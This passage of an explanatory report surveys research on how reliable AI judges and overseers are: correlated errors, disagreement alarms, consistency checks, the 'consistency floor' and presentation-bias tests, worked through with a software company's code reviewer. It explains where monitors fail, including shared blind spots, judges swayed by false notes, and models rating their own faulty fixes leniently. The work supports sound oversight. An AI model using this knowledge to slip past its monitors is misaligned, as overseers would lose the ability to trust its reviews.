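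Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In RewardBench, the judge decides which of two responses to a prompt is better.

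| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy of the best single judge | Panel accuracy expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so a panel of similar models, however large, would be worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. The panel of five was worth 1.96 on average, so the last four judges together added less than one. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on MNLI, which is within the noise, and did worse than its best member on the other three datasets.

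All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. They were still more reliable than split verdicts, where the majority was wrong 37% of the time.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.46. Two standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

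Some of the shared errors are open to dispute. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" answer. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 judges even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best member is somewhat unfair to the panel, since Kohli needed the answer key to know which member was best. The study didn't test code review, where errors may overlap more or less.

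A panel with a similar effective number of judges did better in *SynthAVE*, by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026). Seven models, each with three different prompts, checked whether 12,726 product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a laptop stand's colour. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 model-prompt combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The majority verdict was still right about 95% of the time, three percentage points more often than the best single combination. An expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and found no errors.

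These results are biased in the panel's favor. For 89% of the products, the answer key was the original computer-generated label, which the researchers had accepted because the panel's majority agreed with it. Finding no errors in a hundred checks is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Together, the two studies suggest that a panel may or may not beat its best member, and that a company should measure this on its own work before paying for nine judges.

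The effective number depends only on correlations between pairs of judges, so it doesn't determine how often the whole panel is wrong together. If three judges are each wrong half the time and the errors of every pair are independent, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the cases, or on none. A company that relies on at least one judge catching each bug should count how often the whole panel misses a planted case.

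### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two studies from 2025 found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It compared 71 models from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so wrong answers chosen at random would have matched a third of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

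Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. Accurate models also matched more often, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. The same was true when 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, with human ratings as the comparison.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may tend to choose those. The measure also doesn't work for overseers that can only accept or flag a change. If two such overseers are both wrong, they must have given the same verdict, so the measure would always be 100%. For them, the useful quantity is how often both are wrong at once.

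Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected of two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. On questions with four options, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of answers. If the pair being compared has those accuracies but agrees on 90% of answers, its CAPA is about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

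The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and the cause remains unclear. Like most of the evidence from Kim and colleagues, these results come from multiple-choice questions. The researchers also compared different models, so the results don't show that improving a model makes its errors more like other models' errors.

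Judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this in all nine models they tested as judges of written answers, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, judged 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right, compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

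Buying a more expensive judge, or a different kind of judge, may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another type of automated judge, made correlated errors when they graded against a rubric. The errors were still correlated when each vendor's higher-tier model did the grading. The cause isn't clear from the data. Possible causes included similar training, an overly literal reading of the rubric, and conventions that the human graders followed but never wrote down. If unwritten conventions were the cause, better judges wouldn't help unless somebody rewrote the rubric.

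More similar errors don't necessarily make newer models worse overseers. Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of bad cases, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They both miss 8.8% of bad cases and disagree on 22.4%. If a newer pair each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.6, they both miss 6.4% and disagree on 7.2%. Someone who judged the new pair by how rarely they disagree would think errors had fallen by about two-thirds, but the errors that matter most, the cases both overseers miss, would have fallen by only about a quarter.

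### Errors that leave no trace in the scores

A *common-mode error* is an error that all overseers in a group share, so that comparing or averaging them does not reveal it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an analysis from August 2026, worked out what a panel's scores can and can't reveal about such errors. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's score for an answer is the sum of three parts:

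score = true quality + shared error + the judge's own error.

Let C be the variance of the error all judges share and U the variance of each judge's own error, and assume all these errors are independent. The average score of J judges then has an error variance of C + U/J, so adding judges reduces only the second term. If we measure disagreement as the average squared difference between each judge's score and the panel's mean, its expected value is U·(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on C because the shared error moves every score by the same amount.

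Suppose three judges score a code change 7, 8 and 9 out of ten. If its true quality is 8, one judge was right, one was a point too low and one was a point too high. If its true quality is 5, all three were too generous, by 2, 3 and 4 points. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is any statistic calculated from them. Afrin and Shihab proved that any pattern of shared error could equally be a pattern in the true quality, so no amount of scoring by the same panel can separate the two. Separating them requires a reference point outside the panel or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

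Judges can therefore agree closely and still make large errors. If their errors are large but unrelated, they will disagree often, but their average will stay close to the truth.

Shared errors do more damage when a developer selects the highest-scoring answers. If a model writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score, that score tends to be too high, because selection favours answers that the judges overrate. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected overstatement is at most √(2*v* ln K) plus any fixed bias for that question, where *v* is a bound on the spread of the average error. Going from 10 answers to 100 raises the square-root term by about 40%. Adding judges can reduce *v*, but only down to the level of the shared error.

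Averaging still helped in their experiments. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems. Choosing answers by the five judges' average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than relying on single judges, and it overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The test was narrow, though, because the model writing the answers was so weak that only 3% were correct.

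### Reliable verdicts can be wrong

A reviewer whose instructions wrongly put access checks out of scope will accept the faulty invoice page every time the company reruns the review. Its verdicts are highly reliable in the statistical sense of being consistent, but they are wrong. Rerunning one overseer shows how much its verdicts vary by chance, and comparing two overseers shows how much their verdicts differ, but neither test shows how far those verdicts are from the correct one.

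Some reliability statistics give little information about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test rank people consistently. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct marks were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each answer against a checklist of ten points it might contain, and 180 of the results were usable. The model got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, but its marks had a KR-20 of 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for the correct marks.

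A score of 0.52 doesn't show that the judge was poor, because a perfect judge would have received the same score. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Comparison with the answer key was more useful. It showed that the judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but rejected only 0.1% of the points they contained. An overseer with the same bias would let bad work through but give people little reason to complain, because it would rarely reject good work.

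### Reading a change in the agreement rate

When bad cases are rare, false agreement has little effect on the overall agreement rate. Suppose two overseers judge the same 10,000 changes, of which 100 contain serious bugs. Each flags 90% of the buggy changes and 5% of the acceptable ones, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 18 of the buggy changes and 940 of the acceptable ones, so they agree on 90.4% of the total.

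Suppose the overseers start missing exactly the same bugs and nothing else changes. The 18 disagreements disappear and the agreement rate rises to 90.6%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, but the number of bugs both miss rises from 1 to 10. The company should therefore calculate agreement separately for planted bugs and planted acceptable changes, and record how often both overseers miss the same bug.

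A fall in agreement can mean that one overseer has improved. If the company upgrades its reviewer and the new version catches bugs that the auditor still misses, the two will disagree more often. Engineers can check a sample of the new disagreements to see which overseer is usually right.

A sudden rise in agreement, say from 90% to 97%, is easier to misread, because it looks like an improvement. Both overseers may have become more accurate, or the work may have become easier. But the overseers may also have become more alike, or one may have begun to follow the other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes both routes to a false consensus. Agents that share a base model, training or prompts can make the same errors without communicating, and agents that communicate can drift towards whatever position the others seem to hold. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey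 of AI systems that do science, notes that such exchanges can erode the independence that made disagreement informative. Overseers that need to discuss cases should record their verdicts first.

One way to detect copying is to intervene. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes giving less weight to votes that shift under an intervention, because they probably derive from another agent's vote. The company's simplest intervention would be to rerun the auditor on the same changes with the reviewer's verdicts hidden.

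Shared settings can also create patterns that look like a shared blind spot. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no common pattern of errors across questions when one model's answers were drawn independently, but found one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. Ali exposed this preference by rotating the answer options. The company could check for a similar preference by changing the order in which its prompts list "accept" and "flag".

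The likely causes of a rise leave different evidence elsewhere.

| Cause of the rise | Results on planted cases | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Both overseers improved | More hits or fewer false alarms, and no more joint misses | Engineers side with the new verdicts where old and new versions differ |
| The work became easier | No change on the old planted cases | The overseers still disagree as often as before on last month's changes |
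| The overseers now share a model, prompt or input | Joint misses rise, even if each hit rate holds steady | Disagreement returns when one overseer goes back to its old set-up |
| One overseer copies the other | The copier's misses match the other's | Disagreement returns when the other's verdict is hidden |
| Both stopped flagging, for example because refusals count as acceptances | Both hit rates collapse | The logs contain refusals, errors or empty answers |

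Suppose agreement jumps to 97% in the week after a vendor's update. Of 100 planted bugs, the reviewer catches 88 and the auditor 89, so neither control chart raises an alarm. But the two overseers share 9 misses, out of 12 for the reviewer and 11 for the auditor, and independent errors would have produced only one or two shared misses. The error correlation on these cases is about 0.76. If the company then finds in its records that the update moved both overseers onto the same underlying model, that is a likely cause, which the company can test by moving one of them back.

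## Alarms that need no answer key

When two overseers give opposite verdicts on the same case, one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If they disagree often enough, at least one must be less accurate than its owner requires.

Suppose two judges give opposite pass/fail verdicts on 30 of 100 cases. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 30, so together they made at least 30 errors, and at least one judge made 15 or more. If the owner requires each judge to be right 90% of the time, at least one has failed.

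This minimum can be close to the truth. In the previous section, the two overseers with independent errors disagreed on about 958 of 10,000 changes, so at least one of them must have been wrong on 479 or more. Each was actually wrong on 505. But about 940 of those disagreements were false alarms on acceptable changes, so we can infer very little from the total about missed bugs.

### Trying every possible answer key

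*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a general alarm. The owner first sets a requirement, such as a hit rate above 50% and a false alarm rate below 50%. A program then checks, for every possible answer key, whether all the judges could meet the requirement. If no key allows it, at least one judge has failed, whatever the correct answers are. In its simplest form the alarm uses only totals, so a set of 281 answers has just 282 possible keys to check, from no wrong answers to 281.

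Their example used 281 answers that Google's PaLM 2 model gave to arithmetic problems. Three other models marked each answer as right or wrong. Mistral Large marked only 27 as wrong, so it could have caught more than half of the wrong answers only if there were fewer than 54. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 as right, so it could have accepted more than half of the right answers only if there were fewer than 94. Both conditions could hold for at most 146 answers (53 wrong and 93 right), but there were 281. At least one of the two models must therefore have failed, whatever the correct answers were, and the alarm goes off.

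The correct answers were available in this case, so it is possible to check what the alarm found and what it missed.

| Judge | Answers marked wrong | True hit rate | True false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 57% | 23% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 89% | 52% |

Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo both failed the requirement, but the alarm shows only that at least one of them did, not which one. It also doesn't go off when Mistral Large is paired with Claude Haiku, although Mistral Large missed almost nine in ten wrong answers. That pair's totals are consistent with only 50 answers being wrong, in which case both judges could have met the requirement.

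The method extends to more than two labels, but a published example with three labels is mistaken. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. Two graders, GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, had marked each pair "a" if the first answer was better, "b" if the second was, or "tie". One grader used these labels 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other used them 4, 18 and 3 times. The paper concludes that no answer key puts both graders above 50% on every label, but the following key does.

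| Label | Times in the key | First grader correct | Second grader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 5 (71%) | 4 (57%) |
| b | 13 | 10 (77%) | 13 (100%) |
| tie | 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |

This key also fits the paper's record of how the two graders' labels lined up pair by pair, so the alarm shouldn't go off at 50%. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), puts the trigger for the same data at 46%, which the same key rules out. The alarm goes off only if the owner requires more than two-thirds on every label. To pass that standard, a grader who used "a" 4 times needs a key with at most 5 "a" labels, and the same reasoning allows at most 14 "b" labels and 4 ties. Those limits add up to 23 labels for 25 pairs, so no key lets that grader pass. Judged by the votes of human experts, both graders did fall below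 50% on at least one label, but their totals don't prove it. The method is sound, and anyone who builds such an alarm can check it by having a computer list all 351 combinations of label counts.

For the software company, a more useful requirement would be a hit rate of at least 90% and a false alarm rate of at most 6%. Suppose the reviewer flags 900 of 10,000 changes and the auditor, judging the same changes, flags 200. If the auditor meets the requirement, there are at most 222 bugs, and a reviewer that also meets it could flag at most 808 changes. The reviewer flagged 900, so at least one of the two fails the requirement.

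The alarm is much worse at detecting missed bugs when bugs are rare. Suppose there are 100 bugs and the reviewer misses all of them. It might still flag 495 acceptable changes, while a healthy auditor flags 585. In one possible answer key, the month contained no bugs. Under that key, both false alarm rates are below 6% and neither overseer missed anything, so the alarm doesn't go off. Planted bugs help because the company can discard every key that marks them acceptable.

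An alarm can also mean that the test is at fault. It proves only that no answer key exists under which all the judges meet the requirement, which would also happen if the question had no single correct answer. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests entering any proposed answer key as one more judge. If the alarm goes off only after the key is added, either the key or the judges may be wrong. The same logic applies to human experts, who agreed on about 80% of the MT-Bench comparisons. When two experts disagree on 20% of cases, at least one of them is wrong on at least 10%, if each case has a single correct answer.

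Corrada-Emmanuel compares these alarms to smoke alarms, which signal a problem without identifying its cause, and proposes them as a partial solution to the problem that every overseer needs another overseer. They can't detect common-mode errors, in which the systems being compared all fail in the same way.

### Contradictions within one overseer

An owner with a single overseer can ask it related questions and look for answers that can't all be correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this approach for models whose individual decisions nobody can grade. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. The tester needs to know how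 the correct answers must be related, but not the answers themselves. Software engineers had long used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output they couldn't calculate.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns or castling rights makes no difference to the game, so the program's evaluation shouldn't change. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of these large discrepancies by a factor of only three to seven. An algorithm that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A capable overseer may also contradict itself so rarely that a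 random sample of its work contains no contradictions.

The language models tested contradicted themselves more often. GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only stay the same or improve. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had a longer criminal record.

The software company could run several checks of this kind on its reviewer.

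| Check | What the company does | Result that signals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its opposite | Asks, in separate sessions, whether customers can see only their own invoices and whether any can see somebody else's | The same answer to both |
| Swapped order | Asks which of two bug fixes is better, then asks again with the order reversed | A different fix wins |
| Paraphrase | Renames variables and rewords comments without changing their meaning | The verdict changes |
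| Transitivity | Has the reviewer compare three fixes, two at a time | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| Repeated runs | Submits the same change several times | Mixed verdicts |
| Missing or constant scores | Counts blanks and looks for identical scores | Blanks, or one score for everything |

Disagreement between repeated runs is the easiest alarm to interpret. If the reviewer accepts a change in seven runs out of ten, at least three of its ten verdicts are wrong, whether or not the change should be accepted. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two judges repeatedly on 29 comparison tasks. Their preferences flipped about 14% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56% on one reasoning task, and each judge flipped more than 20% of the time on eight tasks.

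A company could track such a rate from week to week, as it does its results on planted cases. If the reviewer normally reverses its verdict on 14% of resubmitted changes and the company resubmits 200 a week, it should expect about 28 reversals. A count of 43 or more is over three standard deviations above that and worth investigating. A low count is less reassuring than it may seem, because an owner can often make a model repeat itself by removing the randomness from its answers, without correcting its errors.

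Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, combined the swapped-order test with a test of transitivity. They had 13 models compare every pair of answers, in both orders, for 650 questions with six candidate answers each. They measured how often a judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped, and the smallest number of preferences that would have to change for its choices to form a ranking. When all six answers came from the same model, and so were close in quality, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Judges were more consistent when asked to write their own scoring criteria first. People weren't a dependable standard either, since their preferences were inconsistent on about a third of the harder pairs.

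The more consistent models also tended to score better on two benchmarks with human-checked answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. This supports using consistency to choose between judges when labels are scarce, but a consistent judge may still be inaccurate. The 13 models differed widely in ability, and a weak model will tend to be both inconsistent and inaccurate. The correlation might be much lower among overseers that are all capable, or among overseers that someone has tampered with.

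A judge can also contradict itself across formats, by giving answer A the higher score but choosing B when it compares the two directly. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures these conflicts and describes a way to reduce them without retraining the judge. Its baseline for comparisons uses a common practice, which is to present the two answers in both orders and record a tie if the results differ. That is a sensible way to produce a verdict, but an owner who stores only the tie loses the evidence that the judge contradicted itself.

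### When the check itself is wrong

A contradiction proves an error only if the two inputs are related in the way the tester assumed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 tests of this kind on three language models. Some apparent failures were false alarms, because a paraphrase had changed the meaning or because two different answers were both acceptable. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing often takes another model, whose mistakes can affect the test's results. Accept-or-flag verdicts don't need another model to compare them, since a program can do it exactly.

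The right test also depends on what the overseer is supposed to judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) provides a fixed set of tests, including paraphrases, changes to blank lines and spacing, and rewrites that reverse the correct verdict. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that a change of layout shouldn't affect a judge of factual accuracy but may properly affect a judge of professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage. Their system uses an AI agent to read a judge's instructions and design tests to fit them. One test for a toxicity judge adds a politely worded insult to a neutral paragraph, which shouldn't lower the toxicity score.

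Before using each test, Ludwick and Hsiao also check that it suits the judge's purpose, that the new text makes the intended change, and that the expected effect holds for that text. Across five kinds of judge, their system produced 3.7 times as many usable groups of tests as the fixed set. Its ranking of 11 models as judges of factual faithfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the fixed set. But a panel of language models checked the tests, so a mistake common to that panel could let a bad test through.

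Some problems are visible in the scores before any such test. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judges scored 1,200 responses from AI coaches for dental hygiene students on seven qualities, so each judge should have given 8,400 scores. Gemma-4-31B-it left out 137, mostly for correctness and completeness and more often when the prompt was long. Averaging its remaining scores would have overrepresented easier cases. Qwen3.8-27B gave 671 scores that weren't on the five-point scale. In four of the six groups of responses, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions. It may have missed differences between responses, or the coaches may have followed instructions every time, so a constant score is worth investigating but doesn't prove an error.

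Thirty-five of the responses reached the length limit, and nearly all of these ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Four judges marked them down sharply for relevance. Granite-4.2-30B barely marked them down, giving them an average of 0.98 out of 1 compared with 0.99 for the other responses. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the rest. DeShong and colleagues use this screening to decide which judges are worth having an expert check. No dental expert had graded the responses, so passing the screen doesn't show that a judge is right about dentistry.

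### A minimum for shared errors

Combining the checks on a single overseer with a comparison between two can prove that the two share errors, even without knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues, whose formula for false agreement appears in the previous section, pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". An overseer that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two overseers each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and the actual rate of false agreement can't be lower.

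In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two overseers judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both overseers accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the false-agreement rate is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions are visible without an answer key, so the consistency floor is 6%. The other 4 shared errors are hidden because they involve a "flip", where an overseer accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a confident, correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues proved that without labels or extra assumptions, no calculation from the verdicts can guarantee a higher minimum for the false-agreement rate than the consistency floor.

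The researchers tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. Four of the datasets had suitable opposites. They measured each model's judgments in two ways. The first used its text output, specifically the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked if a claim was true. The second used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. Some researchers hope that a model's internals reveal errors that don't show in its text.

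The floor detected 71% to 98% of the false agreement between text outputs, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to say yes, which makes a model accept both a claim and its opposite. When the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did, the floor detected 30% to 78%. After this adjustment, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false on three of the datasets, and the floor could prove without labels that at least 2% to 11% were false.

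Reading the internals helped only because the probes were more accurate. With the same adjustment, two text outputs accepted the same 13.3% of false claims, and two probes accepted the same 9.1%. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the extra overlap from correlated errors barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%, so switching from text to probes didn't make two overseers fail more independently. The probes also had an advantage because they had been trained on labelled claims and the text outputs hadn't.

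Choosing models from different families made their errors less alike but did little to reduce false agreement. For one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. For a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company would therefore learn far more by measuring false agreement between the two overseers it plans to use than by checking that they come from different developers.

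The floor gives a minimum number of shared errors but doesn't identify the hidden ones. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both had accepted, with the most likely errors first. The chance that it ranked a random false claim above a random true one was 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on but only 0.64 on new datasets, and it sometimes did worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On one dataset of simple factual statements, reviewing the top tenth of its list found 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted when the detector had trained on similar statements, and 38% when it hadn't.

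Using both models together gave no improvement over a detector trained on the better one. A simpler score, which ranks a claim as riskier the closer either probe came to rejecting it, beat the detector on new datasets without needing any labelled errors from them. An owner with limited time could reasonably use this score to choose which agreements a person should review first.

These experiments used fixed statements and one-word answers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A code reviewer that reasons at length about another agent's work might share more or fewer errors with its auditor. Writing good opposites is also harder outside a benchmark. If both claims in a pair can be true, an overseer may accept both without error, so the floor is no longer guaranteed.

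### Consistent and wrong

Training an overseer to be consistent can make its errors harder to detect. On a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, Gorbett and colleagues trained one set of probes on a single claim from each pair and another set on both claims. With the first set, the floor caught 20% of the false agreement, and in 50% of it both probes had flipped the pair, calling the true claim false and the false claim true. With the second set, the floor caught only 5%, and the share in which both probes had flipped the pair rose to 73%. Training on both claims had taught the probes to give a claim and its opposite different answers, but they still often got the two answers the wrong way round.

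A consistency check compares an overseer's verdicts with each other, not with the facts. An overseer that reversed every correct verdict would therefore pass every check in the company's table while being wrong every time. It would accept each false claim and reject its opposite. It would prefer the worse of two answers in either order, and its reversed rankings would be transitive. Its verdicts would stay the same across paraphrases and reruns, and its scores would be neither missing nor constant. If the auditor were reversed in the same way, the two would always agree, so alarms based on disagreement wouldn't go off either.

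Real overseers are rarely wrong about everything, but a compromised one may be consistently wrong about one thing, which consistency tests can miss. If someone has edited the reviewer's instructions to exclude access checks, its verdict will stay the same when the owner reruns it, rewords the code's comments or renames the variables. An overseer can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate if its owner keeps retraining it until the contradictions disappear. The owner should keep some consistency tests out of the retraining and use cases with known answers to confirm that accuracy has improved too.

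Tests that predict which way a score should move can catch failures that the other tests miss, because they use a small piece of outside knowledge. The company may not know whether a given change is acceptable, but it knows that deleting a working access check can't make the change safer. If the reviewer gives each change a suspicion score, the company can delete the access check and see whether the score rises. A reviewer with reversed judgment would lower the score, and one that ignored access checks would leave it unchanged.

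## Detecting an overseer swayed by what it reads

The company can leave the code alone instead of deleting an access check, and change only how the code is presented to the reviewer, for example by hiding the agent's explanation or the author's name. The reviewer should still reach the same verdict, because these changes don't affect which verdict is correct.

In a *paired-presentation test*, an overseer judges each case twice in separate sessions, with the same facts but one feature of the presentation changed. The paraphrase check in the previous section is a simple version that treats every change of verdict alike, but this test also considers the direction of the change. An erratic overseer will switch from "flag" to "accept" about as often as from "accept" to "flag", while one swayed by the presentation will switch mostly in one direction.

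### How large a shift, and how many pairs

Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of planted bugs when it sees only the code, but 80% when it also sees the agent's comments. That drop of 10 percentage points doubles the number of bugs it misses. If it instead flagged 10 percentage points more of the acceptable changes, its false alarm rate would triple, from 5% to 15%. The company should test buggy and acceptable changes separately, and decide beforehand how large a shift it will accept.

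To see whether a shift is more than chance, the company can count each pair as +1 if the new presentation turned a flag into an acceptance, −1 if it did the reverse and 0 if the verdict stayed the same. The average of these numbers is the shift, *s*. Their variance, *V*, is the share of pairs that changed either way, minus *s*². A paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, √(*V*/*N*), where *N* is the number of pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about

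*N* = 8*V* ÷ *s*².

| Flags that become acceptances | Acceptances that become flags | Net shift | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of pairs | 5% of pairs | 25 points | about 40 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | about 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | about 470 |
| 8% | 6% | 2 points | about 2,800 |

With 100 planted bugs a week, the company could detect a 10-point shift in about a week and a half, but a 2-point shift would take more than six months. Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces *V*, so the company needs fewer pairs. The formula also works for scores if *V* is the variance of the score differences.

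In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test on judges that could check an agent's work by running code or querying a database. They recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the case with a false note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, an agent had moved the contents of a database, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but then deferred to the note and failed the work.

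A separate model compared the runs with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, it classed 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals as cases like this one, where the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then overrode it. The other two judges also invented evidence or stopped looking once something seemed to support the note. An owner can look for overridden conclusions in a reviewer's logs without knowing the right answer, because the reviewer's findings contradict its verdict.

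Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict of three runs without the note and three with it, which reduces random reversals but does not eliminate them, and they counted only cases that the judge had first got right. A judge that is right 80% of the time on a given case would reverse a correct majority verdict in about 10% of repeats, even with no note. Anyone copying the design should therefore also run a second set without the note and compare the two reversal rates.

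Simple countermeasures made the judges less likely to follow the note, but also less likely to accept a correction when the note was right. Recording the auditor's verdict first, as recommended earlier for overseers that discuss cases, avoids this trade-off.

### Whose work the overseer thinks it is judging

To save money, the company might drop its separate reviewer and ask the coding agent, at the end of each session, whether its change is safe to merge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models in similar arrangements. They compared how a model judged an action when it appeared in a new session as user input with how it judged the same action when it appeared as the model's own earlier output.

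In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software bugs and then rated how likely each was to be correct. The software's own tests determined which fixes worked. The researchers measured discrimination, the chance that a random working fix gets a higher rating than a random faulty one. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its fixes in a new session, 0.92 when it rated them in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated a fix in a single response. So it rated a faulty fix above a working one up to 11% of the time, compared with 1% in a new session. Most of the drop in discrimination came from higher ratings for faulty fixes.

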